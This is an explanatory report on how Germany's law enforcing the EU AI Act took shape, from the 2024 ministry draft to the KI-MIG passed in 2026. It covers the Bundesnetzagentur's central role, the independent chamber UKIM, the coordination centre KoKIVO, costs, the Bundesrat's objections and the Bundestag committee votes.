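# Who steered Germany's law implementing the EU AI Act, from the 2024 draft to the 2026 KI-MIG

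## What Germany had to decide, and the draft of 2024

The KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz (KI-MIG, roughly "AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act") is the German law that names the authorities responsible for enforcing the European Union's AI Act. The Bundestag, Germany's elected parliament, passed it on 11 June 2026, and it has been in force since 29 July 2026. It makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of energy, telecoms, post and rail, the country's central AI authority. Two ministries produced an earlier version, the KI-Marktüberwachungsgesetz (KIMÜG), at the end of 2024. That version never became law, but the KI-MIG kept its basic design.

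The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. As an EU regulation, it binds companies and public bodies directly, so national parliaments don't have to repeat its rules. It bans some practices and requires openness about certain AI systems. Apart from the bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These are systems with a listed sensitive use, such as policing or education, and systems in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Member states had to arrange most of what enforcement requires, including offices, staff and a point of contact.

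### What the AI Act left to the member states

Article 70 of the AI Act gave each member state until 2 August 2025 to name at least two kinds of authority, as the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. A notifying authority approves and oversees the organisations that certify high-risk AI systems. A market surveillance authority checks systems on the market or in use, and can order corrections or impose fines. One market surveillance authority must also serve as the single contact point for the EU, the other member states and the public. States also had to set rules on penalties and open at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which developers can try out AI systems. Before that, each state had to publish a list of its bodies that protect fundamental rights by 2 November 2024, according to a policy paper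 by the Weizenbaum-Institut, a Berlin research institute.

Within these limits, governments were fairly free to decide, as the European Commission told the Bundestag's digital committee in May 2024 in its *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zum Fragenkatalog* (2024). Where a product or a bank already had a supervisor, the AI Act made that supervisor the default for AI as well, though member states could depart from this. For AI in law enforcement, border control, justice and elections, Article 74(8) let a member state appoint either its data protection authorities or any other body that met the same strict conditions of independence. Much of the German argument in 2024 was about this choice.

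Germany could not decide who would enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the large models that underlie chatbots and many other products. Article 88 gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce them, and the Commission acts through its AI Office. Under those rules, developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the dangers they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A German authority therefore cannot order a developer to change how it tests whether, for example, a frontier model could help someone build weapons. It can act on particular systems and uses, such as software that screens job applicants, face recognition used by police, or an app that manipulates people in a way the AI Act bans. But where one company makes both the model and the system built on it, Article 75, as adopted in 2024, gives the AI Office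 powers over the system as well.

In their slide presentation *Die europäische KI Verordnung*, the two German ministries in charge, BMWK and BMJ, divided the tasks the same way. They listed penalties, the structure of authorities, the sandbox and a database of AI systems in critical infrastructure as national. They listed guidelines, codes of practice and the working groups of the AI Board as European. The member states sit on the Board, and one of its working groups covers general-purpose AI.

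### How a German bill becomes law

A government bill in Germany starts as a *Referentenentwurf*, a draft by ministry officials. The lead ministry agrees on the text with the other ministries and consults the Länder (the 16 states), associations and experts. The cabinet then adopts the bill and sends it to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, which can comment before the Bundestag starts work. The Bundestag refers the bill to its committees, may amend it, and votes on it. The Bundesrat then considers it again, and the Federal President signs it.

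The government can shorten the first wait by marking a bill as specially urgent, as it did with the KI-MIG. In his covering letter in the Bundesregierung's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), Chancellor Friedrich Merz sent the bill to the Bundestag and promised that the Bundesrat's opinion would follow. Bills lapse if they are unfinished when a Bundestag's term ends, and the next government has to start again from the cabinet stage or earlier. The 2024 draft did not reach the cabinet stage.

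### Who wrote the 2024 draft

The title page of *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* lists two authors, the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action (BMWK), under the Green politician Robert Habeck, and the Federal Ministry of Justice (BMJ). The digital ministry is absent because a December 2021 decree by Chancellor Olaf Scholz had given the economy and justice ministries joint charge of the AI Act negotiations. The digital and transport ministry, under Volker Wissing, had the narrower job of presenting the government's agreed position at meetings of the EU's telecoms ministers. *Nationale Umsetzung des AI Act in Deutschland*, the government's September 2024 reply to 30 questions from the conservative CDU/CSU, then in opposition, confirmed that BMWK and BMJ would also lead on the German law.

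The reply is otherwise thin. The CDU/CSU asked what role the Bundesnetzagentur, the data protection authorities and the cybersecurity office would get, and how the government would keep federal and Land authorities from duplicating each other's work. The government answered nearly all of these questions by saying that ministries were still discussing them. It did commit to taking the law to cabinet in the first quarter of 2025. It also admitted that the 2025 budget plan included no money for the law, because the plans for it were not far enough along.

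In an interview that spring, *Volker Wissing*, the journalist Falk Steiner asked Wissing who would become the German AI supervisor, and he replied, "The Federal Network Agency" (the Bundesnetzagentur). Insight EU (2024) reported that some of the nine experts at a Bundestag hearing on 15 May 2024 proposed the same agency. Later that year the Green-led economy ministry (BMWK) announced in a weekend LinkedIn post that it had an agreement, but explained the contents only when a news site asked. According to heise online's *AI regulation*, it had settled the "basic principles" with the justice ministry, then still held by the liberal FDP. The Bundesnetzagentur would have the central role, and specialist regulators would keep their own fields.

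The draft that put this into legal form is undated and names no minister. Vitako, the association of municipal IT providers, dates it to 4 December 2024 in its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Einführung eines praxistauglichen Durchführungsgesetzes der KI-Verordnung (AI Act) auf nationaler Ebene* (2025). That date fits with press coverage, as the Universität des Saarlandes notes that the newsletter Tagesspiegel Background reported on a new draft on 13 January 2025.

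Marco Buschmann of the FDP ran the justice ministry until the coalition broke apart in early November 2024, when he left the government with his party. Wissing left the FDP instead, stayed in the cabinet and took over the justice ministry on top of his own. If Vitako's date is right, then, Wissing headed one of the two ministries on the title page when the draft appeared, although his digital ministry had no share in writing it. The two ministries on the title page had agreed on the central choice, the Bundesnetzagentur, while Buschmann was still in office, so Wissing inherited a decision that he had favoured in public.

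### The design

The draft made the Bundesnetzagentur both market surveillance authority and notifying authority wherever the law did not name another body. BMWK and BMJ intended this for fields that no product regulator covered: biometrics, critical infrastructure, AI at work and in schools, basic public services, policing, migration, asylum, border control and the courts. In these fields the agency would enforce the AI Act's bans and transparency duties as well as the high-risk rules. It would also be the single contact point, run the national sandbox and take complaints from anyone, passing them on where another authority was responsible. If a developer asked to test a high-risk system in real conditions outside the sandbox and the agency did not answer within 30 days, the test would count as approved.

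The draft left existing regulators in charge of their fields. Authorities that already checked machinery, toys or medical devices under EU product law would also check the AI in them. Financial supervisors, chiefly the federal authority BaFin, would oversee AI that banks and insurers use in their financial business. The AI Act allowed other choices in both cases, but the ministries declined them, reasoning that a second supervisor would only burden the companies. Press and broadcasting stayed with the Länder. BMWK and BMJ had also considered two simpler arrangements. The first was a single authority for all AI products, perhaps set up through a treaty with the Länder, but they thought this would be impossible to finish by August 2025. The second was supervision entirely by the Länder, which they feared would lead to different readings of the same law.

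The ministries knew that this left responsibility split among many authorities, so they proposed a coordination and competence centre inside the Bundesnetzagentur, the Koordinierungs- und Kompetenzzentrum KI-VO (KoKIVO). It would lend technical experts to any other AI authority that asked, so that dozens of offices would not each have to hire their own. It would also work towards common answers to legal questions that arise in every field, publish guidance for small companies and start-ups, run training and take part in technical standard-setting. KoKIVO could advise authorities and bring them together, but the draft gave it no power to overrule a regulator that interpreted the AI Act differently.

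The draft set up a separate body, the Unabhängige Marktüberwachungskammer (UKIM), or independent market surveillance chamber, for the sensitive uses in Article 74(8). Its members were to be the president of the Bundesnetzagentur, as chair, and the agency's two vice-presidents. They would decide by simple majority, with the chair's vote breaking ties, and could not take instructions from anyone. The chamber could use the agency's staff and budget. It would run its cases from opening to final decision, so it could also start investigations on its own initiative.

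BMWK and BMJ modelled UKIM on the ruling chambers in which the agency already decides other regulatory cases. They had considered making the whole agency or one department independent, but chose a chamber as the best balance between the legal requirements and practicality. They argued that EU law requires a formal appointment procedure and freedom from instructions, and that the Federal President already appoints all three officials under a statute that fixes their terms. Whether that was enough became a dispute when the Bundestag took up the KI-MIG. The draft also limited what UKIM could examine. When police use AI to identify people in recorded footage, the chamber could check the system but not the individual search, because courts can already review the search.

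Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the market surveillance authority certifies certain high-risk systems before police, immigration or asylum authorities put them into service. The same agency would have both certified these systems and supervised them afterwards, a consequence that appears only in the explanatory notes. The arrangement comes from the EU regulation, so it would have applied to any German authority given the role.

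### The data protection authorities' bid

The strongest rival for the role was the Datenschutzkonferenz, the conference of Germany's federal and Land data protection authorities. Months earlier, on 3 May 2024, it had offered to take on market surveillance for AI (*Nationale Zuständigkeiten für die Verordnung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI-VO)*, 2024). Under its plan, the federal data protection commissioner would supervise AI systems sold nationwide and represent Germany on the AI Board. The Land authorities would mainly supervise AI that companies and public bodies develop or use internally. Regulators of cars, finance and critical infrastructure could keep their fields.

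The authorities' practical argument was that they would be involved anyway, because most AI systems process personal data and the EU's data protection law continues to apply to them. A company would therefore face two supervisors unless one office did both jobs. The authorities also pointed to their independence, their experience with complaints, and their procedures for reaching common positions within Germany and across Europe. They said the AI Act already made them the supervisors for policing, elections, border control and justice, but this went too far, since Article 74(8) names them as one of two options. In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which unites the EU's data protection authorities, supported the same position in a statement (EDPB, 2024). heise online's *EU data protectionists want to take control of the AI regulation* described the statement as EU-wide support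 for the German bid.

BMWK and BMJ answered in the notes to their draft that even the narrow field of policing and justice should not go to the data protection authorities. They argued that splitting the work would blur responsibilities, leave companies with several contacts and make authorities compete for scarce AI specialists. They added that data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience of regulating products, whereas the ministries read the AI Act as aiming above all at uniform market rules and legal certainty.

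The complaint about splitting the work is not very convincing, because the same draft left AI supervision with many product and financial regulators and then needed KoKIVO to coordinate them. The point about products is stronger. The Datenschutzkonferenz also described the AI Act as essentially product regulation, but concluded that Land authorities should lead, because the Länder normally supervise products in Germany. The main disagreement was therefore over whether federal or Land authorities should lead. In 2026, heise online's *AI Act* observed that the data protection authorities' model would have given the Länder more weight. BMWK and BMJ wanted one federal agency to set the approach wherever no other regulator was already responsible. Under their draft, the data protection authorities, the cybersecurity office and the competition authority kept a right to be involved in cases that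 touched their own fields.

### The coalition ends

The coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and FDP collapsed on 6 November 2024, when Scholz dismissed his finance minister, the FDP leader Christian Lindner. The next day an industry association, the KI Bundesverband (2024), called for new elections and warned against delaying urgent bills indefinitely. If Vitako's date for the draft is correct, officials kept working on it after the collapse. But Scholz now led a minority government, so any bill would have needed opposition votes.

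The text was also unfinished. BMWK and BMJ had worked out what the Bundesnetzagentur would need, down to 99.7 specialist posts, but not how to split the cost. A bracketed sentence divides it between their two budgets "in the ratio x:y". Another bracket leaves the costs of BaFin, the Länder and the municipalities for the cabinet version, but no cabinet version followed. Germany elected a new Bundestag on 23 February 2025, in the middle of the quarter for which the government had promised a decision, and the draft stayed in the ministries.

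## Wildberger's ministry rewrites the bill, 2025 to March 2026

Friedrich Merz took office as chancellor on 6 May 2025, leading a coalition of CDU/CSU and Social Democrats. The same day he set up a new digital ministry, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung (BMDS). Its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had run the electronics retailer Ceconomy. Philipp Amthor and Thomas Jarzombek, both CDU members of the Bundestag, became his parliamentary state secretaries, and Markus Richter and Luise Hölscher became the state secretaries who run the administration. The BMDS became the single lead ministry for the AI Act, which the economy and justice ministries had shared since 2021. Merz's covering letter to the Bundestag names the BMDS as the lead ministry but does not name the officials who drafted the bill.

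The change also settled who would pay, which the 2024 draft had left open. The cabinet bill, published as the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), charges the Bundesnetzagentur's new costs to the BMDS, which also oversees that part of the agency's work.

### From the September draft to the cabinet bill

The ministry's first version is dated 11 September 2025, almost six weeks after the EU deadline. The introduction to the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) still gives 2 August 2025 as the deadline for member states, and the cost figures are blank. The cabinet adopted the bill on 11 February 2026 and sent it to the Bundesrat two days later.

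The new name, KI-MIG, was already in the September draft. It added the promotion of innovation to market surveillance, but much of the substance came from 2024. Guidance, training and work on technical standards, for example, had been tasks of KoKIVO, the coordination centre. In September the ministry removed them from the centre's list, and the cabinet bill assigns them to the Bundesnetzagentur as a whole. Under the cabinet bill, the agency must also give a non-binding opinion to public bodies that ask whether their software counts as AI, or as high-risk, if the ministry responsible for them has first agreed to pay for the service. The agency then publishes its main reasons so that others with similar software can use them.

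The sandbox also stayed with the Bundesnetzagentur, as in the 2024 draft. Under the cabinet bill, the agency must run at least one sandbox, and other AI authorities, including those of the Länder, may open their own. The AI Act gives small companies and start-ups priority access. The bill extends this to universities, their spin-offs and research institutes if their work is close to application and helps a system reach the market. The BMDS may settle the details by ordinance without the Bundesrat's consent.

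The cabinet bill also keeps the rule from the 2024 draft that a test in real conditions counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. The AI Act leaves this choice to national law. The rule applies to whichever market surveillance authority is responsible, so a small Land office has the same 30 days as the Bundesnetzagentur. The authority can still monitor the test once it is running.

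The largest change between September and February moved some supervision to the Länder. The September draft made the Bundesnetzagentur responsible wherever it named no other authority, which included AI used by Land police forces, state schools and town halls. The cabinet bill gives all of these to authorities that the Länder choose. UKIM, the independent chamber for policing, migration and justice, therefore lost the Land police and courts and kept mainly federal bodies such as the federal police. The cabinet bill also assigns AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising to Land authorities, which the September draft's list of supervisors had not done.

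The powers of other supervisors changed as well. In September, BaFin, the financial supervisor, was to oversee only high-risk systems, but the cabinet bill gives it oversight of every AI system directly connected with regulated financial business. The Bundesnetzagentur may act against a federal tax authority only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two do not agree in time, the case passes to the finance ministry, which would then be judging its own administration.

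The Bundesnetzagentur also lost its role as the default notifying authority. Existing product authorities would approve the certifiers in their own fields. For biometric systems, the cybersecurity office (BSI) would do so until Germany named an authority under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The explanatory notes, however, still list the Bundesnetzagentur as a notifying authority and set aside about €108,000 a year for the work.

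### A bank, a school and a machine

When a bank uses AI to score credit applicants, BaFin supervises the system, because credit scoring is directly connected with the bank's regulated business. This holds even for a large bank that the European Central Bank supervises, since the AI Act gives the central bank no market surveillance role. If the same bank uses AI to sort job applications, the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible for that system.

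A clause in the bill puts Land bodies that sell, introduce or use AI under an authority named by their Land. If a state school uses AI to grade pupils' work, that authority can order the school to correct a problem but can't fine it, because the bill exempts public bodies from fines. As the clause is worded, a private company that sells the grading software would still answer to the Bundesnetzagentur, so two authorities could examine the same product.

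For a machine whose safety depends on AI, the authority that already checks machinery, usually a Land authority, also checks the AI. It enforces the AI Act's bans and transparency duties for such products as well as the high-risk rules, and KoKIVO can only advise it.

### Posts and money

In the 2026 debates, speakers said the law would require 43 new federal posts and cost the federation more than €13 million a year and the Länder €33 million. All three figures come from the bill, but the two federal figures cover only the Bundesnetzagentur, and four other federal bodies would also need staff.

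| Federal body | New posts | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | 43 | €13.5 million |
| BSI (cybersecurity) | 13 | €2.5 million |
| ZITiS (technology for security agencies) | 8 | €1.5 million |
| BAuA (occupational safety) | 5 | €1.0 million |
| Federal data protection commissioner | 4.6 | €1.0 million |

That makes 73.6 posts. BaFin is not in the table because it recovers its costs from the companies it supervises, but its estimated working hours amount to about 20 more posts.

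The €13 million and the €33 million also come from different calculations. The first is a budget figure that includes overheads. The second is an estimate of the administrative effort the law causes. By that estimate, the federal share is €15.9 million and the share of the Länder and municipalities is €33.1 million. By either measure, the Länder would carry most of the cost. Their estimated working hours equal roughly 230 full-time posts, mostly in the offices that check products.

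The comparison with 2024 is fairer because both drafts count permanent posts at the Bundesnetzagentur and separate specialists from support staff. BMWK and BMJ had planned 99.7 specialist and 29.3 support posts, 129 in all, while the cabinet bill has 33.2 and 9.8. Some of the work had gone, since the agency no longer supervised AI in Land authorities and schools. But 33.2 is one third of 99.7, to one decimal place, which looks more like a budget decision than a fresh count of the work. The ministry does not mention the earlier figure in its calculation, but it acknowledges that the estimates are very uncertain and plans to review the whole structure within three years.

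The bill also gives working hours for each task. Market surveillance takes up about 18 of the 43 posts, complaints and real-world tests just under six each, and the sandbox a little over three. KoKIVO gets four, which is very few for the number of authorities it has to support. The ministry also planned to contract outside specialists.

### The case against a single authority

The ministry argued on practical grounds that nobody can judge the AI in a machine, a toy or a medical device separately from the product. Like BMWK and BMJ before it, the ministry also wanted companies to keep the supervisory authority they already knew, without adding a second one.

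The government said that businesses in the affected sectors had widely asked for this, and they got it. It also said that it had considered the submissions it received, but that none had substantially determined the bill. The bill added priority sandbox access for research. It also promised civil society, trade unions, business and science regular involvement in KoKIVO's work, which the September draft had not.

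Under the constitutional argument, a federal office may not supervise the Länder's public bodies, because the Länder are states in their own right. Nor may the Bundesnetzagentur make binding decisions for a Land authority, because Germany's Basic Law generally forbids mixing federal and Land administration. This is why state schools and Land police left the agency's remit and why KoKIVO can only advise. But the argument doesn't explain why the Länder should check machines made by private companies, since the AI Act let Germany choose another supervisor for products and the same bill gives the Bundesnetzagentur nationwide control of private companies' recruitment software. The decision on products therefore rested on the practical argument.

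The ministry opposed a single authority for all AI, mainly by repeating the 2024 argument that there was no time to create one before the EU deadline. By February 2026, that deadline was six months past, which made the argument much weaker.

### The Bundesrat's objections and the government's reply

On 27 March 2026 the Bundesrat (2026) adopted an opinion with 18 points. In it, the Länder governments asked the federation to take over work from them, although the Länder usually defend their powers against it. In its written reply, the Bundesregierung (2026) accepted none of the 18 points outright and promised to examine three ideas further.

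The Bundesrat first demanded a change that would have overturned the bill's design: deleting the clause on existing product authorities and giving their AI work to the Bundesnetzagentur. It argued that the bill would otherwise create parallel structures in the federation and the Länder, and that "one authority, one product" was the wrong principle here. The government answered that the risk of an AI system depends on the product around it. Both sides objected to duplication, but the government meant two supervisors for one company, while the Bundesrat meant 16 Länder hiring the same scarce experts. As a fallback, the Bundesrat asked that the Bundesnetzagentur enforce the AI Act's bans everywhere. The government refused this too, because a company would then face one authority for the bans and another for the high-risk rules.

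The Bundesrat had a stronger political argument on AI in public bodies. On 4 December 2025 Merz and the heads of the Land governments had agreed to pool complex administrative work and named the AI Act as a suitable case. The cabinet bill, ten weeks later, contained no way to do this. The Bundesrat therefore proposed a clause that would let any Land transfer its supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur by treaty, and asked the government to examine central supervision for the whole country. The government said it was examining both.

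It was also examining a Bundesrat proposal on tax software. One Land often develops a program that all 16 use, so up to 16 authorities might assess the same AI system. The Bundesrat wanted the developing Land's authority to decide for all of them, as long as the other Länder used the system unchanged.

The government was less receptive to a broader version of this idea, under the motto "one checks for all". The Bundesrat wanted KoKIVO to study how authorities could be bound by each other's assessments. The government replied that KoKIVO could only advise Land authorities and should not evaluate a structure to which it belonged. It had not finished examining whether the Länder could arrange such a system among themselves. The Bundesrat also warned that conflicting assessments could delay the police in using AI. The government rejected that point too, but repeated the warning almost word for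 word and called for close coordination.

The Länder had also asked for a year to set up their new authorities. The government replied that the general rule would apply in the meantime, so the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise Land bodies for 12 months. The government considered this just as unconstitutional as permanent supervision.

In its opinion, the Bundesrat wanted BaFin to supervise AI with any connection to financial business, and it asked whether splitting a bank's supervision between two authorities would duplicate structures. The government gave staff recruitment as its example of work outside BaFin's expertise and expected authorities to settle borderline cases quickly. It did not address the opinion's harder example, AI for a bank's risk management, which the AI Act's recitals link to financial supervision.

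The Bundesrat doubted that UKIM, a chamber made up of the Bundesnetzagentur's leadership, met the EU's conditions for independence. It asked whether the data protection authorities could take part, to avoid infringement proceedings against Germany. The government replied in three sentences that it had already examined the question and that the chamber met the conditions.

The remaining requests on powers and procedure failed as well:

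| What the Bundesrat asked for | The government's answer |
|---|---|
| An express right for the Länder to run sandboxes, with their own rules on who supervises them | Unnecessary, since the bill already lets Land authorities open them |
| The Bundesnetzagentur as notifying authority for products during the first 12 months | Incompatible with the structure, and a temporary solution would not create legal certainty |
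| A check for gaps in the list of notifying authorities | No gap, since the list covers every case in which outside certification is compulsory |
| KoKIVO's support for further authorities, and help for the Länder in building expertise | Already covered |
| No access to confidential tax data for AI supervisors | Access stays, but supervisors must show that they need the data |
| A Bundesrat vote on the sandbox ordinance | Unnecessary, since the ordinance covers only the Bundesnetzagentur's sandbox |
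| A clearer split between sandbox and supervision, so that companies don't face two authorities | The authorities must cooperate, and the usual supervisor remains responsible afterwards |

The Bundesrat also criticised the plan for a sandbox without computing infrastructure. The government had budgeted only for regulatory advice, but replied that it had set aside the money the agency needed.

Finally, the Bundesrat wanted the federal government to pay for the new tasks. It also called the cost estimates unreliable, saying the Länder had too little time to answer the surveys of October 2025 and January 2026. The government had extrapolated from Länder that account for 76.5 per cent of all Land market surveillance, and it saw no concrete reason to doubt the result. It answered the demand for federal funding by citing the Basic Law, under which the Länder normally carry out EU law themselves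 and each level of government pays for its own tasks.

The Bundesrat had the stronger argument about the cost estimates. The bill puts the one-off cost for all 16 Länder and their municipalities at €28,000, while the Bundesnetzagentur alone would need €3 million, mainly for a new IT system. The cost table also has no separate line for supervising Land police, schools and town halls, although this task was new in the cabinet bill and most Länder would have to set up offices for it from scratch.

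## The Bundestag committee, its rapporteurs and the final law

The Bundestag held its first reading of the bill on 20 March 2026, a week before the Bundesrat adopted an opinion objecting to it. It referred the bill to its Committee on Digital Affairs and State Modernisation. The committee's chair, Hansjörg Durz, belongs to the CSU, the Bavarian party that shares a parliamentary group with Merz's CDU.

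### The rapporteurs

Each parliamentary group names one committee member as its rapporteur for a bill. The rapporteur studies the bill, recommends how the group should vote and negotiates changes with the other rapporteurs. Rapporteurs can't change a bill on their own, because every amendment needs a majority in the committee and then in the full Bundestag. The rapporteurs for the KI-MIG were Marvin Schulz (CDU/CSU), Carolin Wagner (SPD, the Social Democrats), Robin Jünger (AfD, a far-right party), Rebecca Lenhard (Greens) and Sonja Lemke (Die Linke, a left-wing party).

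Only Schulz and Wagner came from the coalition, which has that majority. If they agreed on a change and their groups backed it, it was almost certain to become law. The other three rapporteurs needed coalition votes for anything they proposed. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), every change the committee recommended came from a single motion by the CDU/CSU and SPD. The motion was filed in the names of the two groups, so it is unclear how much of it Schulz and Wagner wrote and how much came from the BMDS.

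Five other committees gave opinions: interior, legal affairs and consumer protection, budget, labour and social affairs, and culture and media. All five met on 10 June, the day of the lead committee's final session, and recommended the bill with the coalition's changes. The compromise was already finished by then, so they could do little more than endorse it.

The committee also dealt with a petition for a permanent authority to approve and monitor AI technologies affecting copyright, jobs, safety and social life. It considered the request partly met because the bill names supervisors. But the AI Act does not require general approval before a company releases an AI system, and the KI-MIG could not add such a requirement.

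### The hearing of 23 March

The committee had agreed on 25 February to hold a public hearing, and it heard ten experts three days after the first reading.

| Expert | Organisation |
|---|---|
| Miika Blinn | Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, the federation of consumer organisations |
| Jonas Botta | German Research Institute for Public Administration |
| Lajla Fetic | appliedAI Institute for Europe |
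| Patrick Glauner | Deggendorf Institute of Technology |
| Robert Kilian | KI Bundesverband, the association of AI companies |
| Klaus Müller | Bundesnetzagentur (president) |
| Marvin Pawelczyk | Bitkom, the digital industry association |
| Claudia Plattner | BSI, the cybersecurity office (president) |
| Pia Sombetzki | AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions |
| Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider | Federal data protection commissioner |

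Müller, Plattner and Specht-Riemenschneider headed authorities that would gain tasks and posts under the bill. The Datenschutzkonferenz's 2024 plan would also have had Specht-Riemenschneider's office supervise AI systems sold nationwide. Nobody on the list represented a Land government or a Land market surveillance authority, although the Länder would bear most of the cost.

The committee's report does not summarise what the experts asked for and refers readers to the video recording. A month earlier, *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026), from Kilian's association, the KI Bundesverband, had welcomed KoKIVO as the first clear contact for companies, especially start-ups and smaller firms, but called for changes to avoid bureaucracy and disadvantages for Germany as a business location. The coalition later gave KoKIVO a more active role, which fits the association's support for the centre,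 though the committee did not credit any particular expert with the idea.

The Greens complained that the coalition had submitted its motion at short notice and had adopted too little of the experts' advice. The SPD said one of the main changes had come from a "practice check", in which authorities and companies had tried out how the law would work.

### What the coalition changed

The coalition left the division of work between the authorities almost unchanged and focused on how they would cooperate. KoKIVO must now set up a federal-state committee on AI, the Bund-Länder-Ausschuss Künstliche Intelligenz. Its members are the AI market surveillance authorities of the federation and the Länder, along with the future supervisor under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. They are to discuss actual cases and work towards a uniform reading of the AI Act, but their agreements do not bind them. The Bundesrat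 had gone further, asking for a study of how one authority's assessment could bind all the others.

KoKIVO may also offer training, general information and recommendations for inspections whenever it thinks they are needed. The training can cover risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination by AI systems. The recommendations are not binding either. The ministry had removed training from the centre's tasks in September 2025, so the coalition partly reversed that decision. The coalition also came close to meeting the Bundesrat's request that KoKIVO help the Länder build up expertise, which the government had dismissed as already covered.

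The cabinet bill had mentioned a review within three years only in its explanatory notes. The coalition wrote two evaluations into the law and required the government to report on both to the Bundestag. The first is due within 18 months, by the end of January 2028, and covers how the authorities have carried out their new duties and cooperated. The second, due by the end of July 2029, covers whether the structure is effective, favours innovation and keeps bureaucracy low. For the second evaluation, the government must consider the views of companies, consumer groups, employers, trade unions and civil society. It must also ask the authorities whether they have enough money, staff and technology.

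The first evaluation will probably show little about the supervision of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an EU amendment to the AI Act that was close to adoption when the committee voted, postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Even if the government takes the full 18 months, it will have less than two months of experience with the first of these duties.

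The Omnibus also changed the rules for machinery, so the coalition had to adapt the bill. Machinery moves to a part of the AI Act under which the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028. The coalition made sure that the authorities that check machines could still call on KoKIVO and on BAuA, the federal occupational safety institute. It also adjusted the bill to reflect the extension of the AI Act's rules on real-world testing to AI in products such as toys and medical devices.

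The coalition also added a national register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, such as systems that help keep power or water supplies safe. The AI Act requires this registration, but the cabinet bill did not provide for it. The Bundesnetzagentur keeps the register, which is not public. Providers must enter their systems before putting them on the market or into service, and federal bodies must register before using one. Public bodies of the Länder are exempt. The agency may pass entries only to the responsible market surveillance authority, the Commission and other bodies named in the AI Act.

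Several smaller changes affect people who have to find the right office:

- The complaints system must be accessible and easy to use, and it must let people file complaints with enough detail and reasoning. The government had put most of this only in the explanatory notes.
- The Bundesnetzagentur must publish on its website which authority is responsible for what.
- Independent insurance and investment brokers answer to the Bundesnetzagentur for their AI.
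- The Länder may name single contacts for KoKIVO and the complaints office in fields where this was not yet possible.

The finance ministry also gained a veto over Bundesnetzagentur action against the VBL, the pension institution for public employees, which the ministry supervises. The bill already required the ministry's agreement before the Bundesnetzagentur could act against a federal tax authority.

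### The resolution

Along with the bill, the coalition proposed a resolution, which expresses the Bundestag's wishes but does not bind the government. In the text that the Bundestag (2026) adopted, the digital committee promises to discuss the AI Act and the KI-MIG every six months with people from public administration, business, civil society and science. The Bundestag also asks the government to check regularly whether the Bundesnetzagentur's advice is efficient, effective and practical, and the agency is to develop indicators for this. The "one-stop shop" remains a goal, as far as Germany's federal system permits.

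The Greens had wanted a permanent, independent AI advisory board with its own office and budget and extensive rights to information. The half-yearly meetings give outside experts regular access to members of the Bundestag, but no right to see the authorities' files, and a later committee could stop holding the meetings. The Greens also asked for binding deadlines for handling complaints and an annual government report on the authorities' resources, but the coalition's motion includes neither.

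### The dispute over UKIM

UKIM, the independent chamber for AI in policing, migration and justice, consists of the Bundesnetzagentur's leaders. Die Linke argued that this overlap probably breaches the AI Act's independence requirements. The Greens wanted the chamber placed in an independent unit, on the model of the German law that implements the EU's rules for online platforms. That law puts its coordinator in a unit inside the Bundesnetzagentur that is protected from outside instructions, so the Greens' proposal could have left the work with the agency.

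The legal test comes from Articles 41 to 44 of the EU's directive on data protection in law enforcement, which Article 74(8) of the AI Act applies to these supervisors. The directive requires that members be free from outside influence and be appointed through a transparent procedure, and that the authority have a separate public budget and its own staff, directed only by its members. The Bundesrat based its doubts about the chamber on these articles, and the Bundesregierung passed those doubts on to the Bundestag.

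The government had replied only that the chamber met the conditions. The reasons BMWK and BMJ gave in 2024 for the design are a serious answer on appointments and instructions. The chamber's members manage the agency, so they can also direct its staff.

Those reasons are weaker on the separate budget, because the 2024 draft had the chamber draw on the agency's money. The overlap also causes a practical problem. The BMDS oversees the Bundesnetzagentur's other AI work, so the agency's president works under a federal ministry in most AI cases but must be fully independent of the federal government when a case concerns the federal police. The critics therefore have the better case, although only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question. The coalition did not change the clause, and for unchanged clauses the committee only referred to the government's reasons.

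### The votes of June and July

The lead committee voted on 10 June 2026. The opposition groups disagreed with each other almost as much as with the coalition:

| Group | Bill as amended | Coalition's amendments | Coalition's resolution | Greens' resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | For | For | For | Against |
| SPD | For | For | For | Against |
| AfD | Against | Against | Abstained | Against |
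| Greens | Against | Abstained | Abstained | For |
| Die Linke | Abstained | For | Against | For |

The CDU/CSU argued that the law used existing structures instead of adding bureaucracy, and that the sandbox would let start-ups try out applications before selling them. It defended the two evaluations by saying that nobody could foresee how AI would develop. The SPD stressed that it had won regular talks with civil society and science, the early evaluation, and the federal-state committee in the negotiations. It expected the committee to make decisions more uniform.

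The AfD criticised what it saw as a bloated new bureaucracy, with responsibility spread over six federal authorities and 16 in the Länder. It also objected that the federation refused to compensate the Länder for their costs. The annual cost it cited, €49 million, was correct, but about two thirds of that falls on the Länder and municipalities. Much of its argument repeated the Bundesrat's opinion, in which Land governments led by the coalition parties had complained about duplicate structures.

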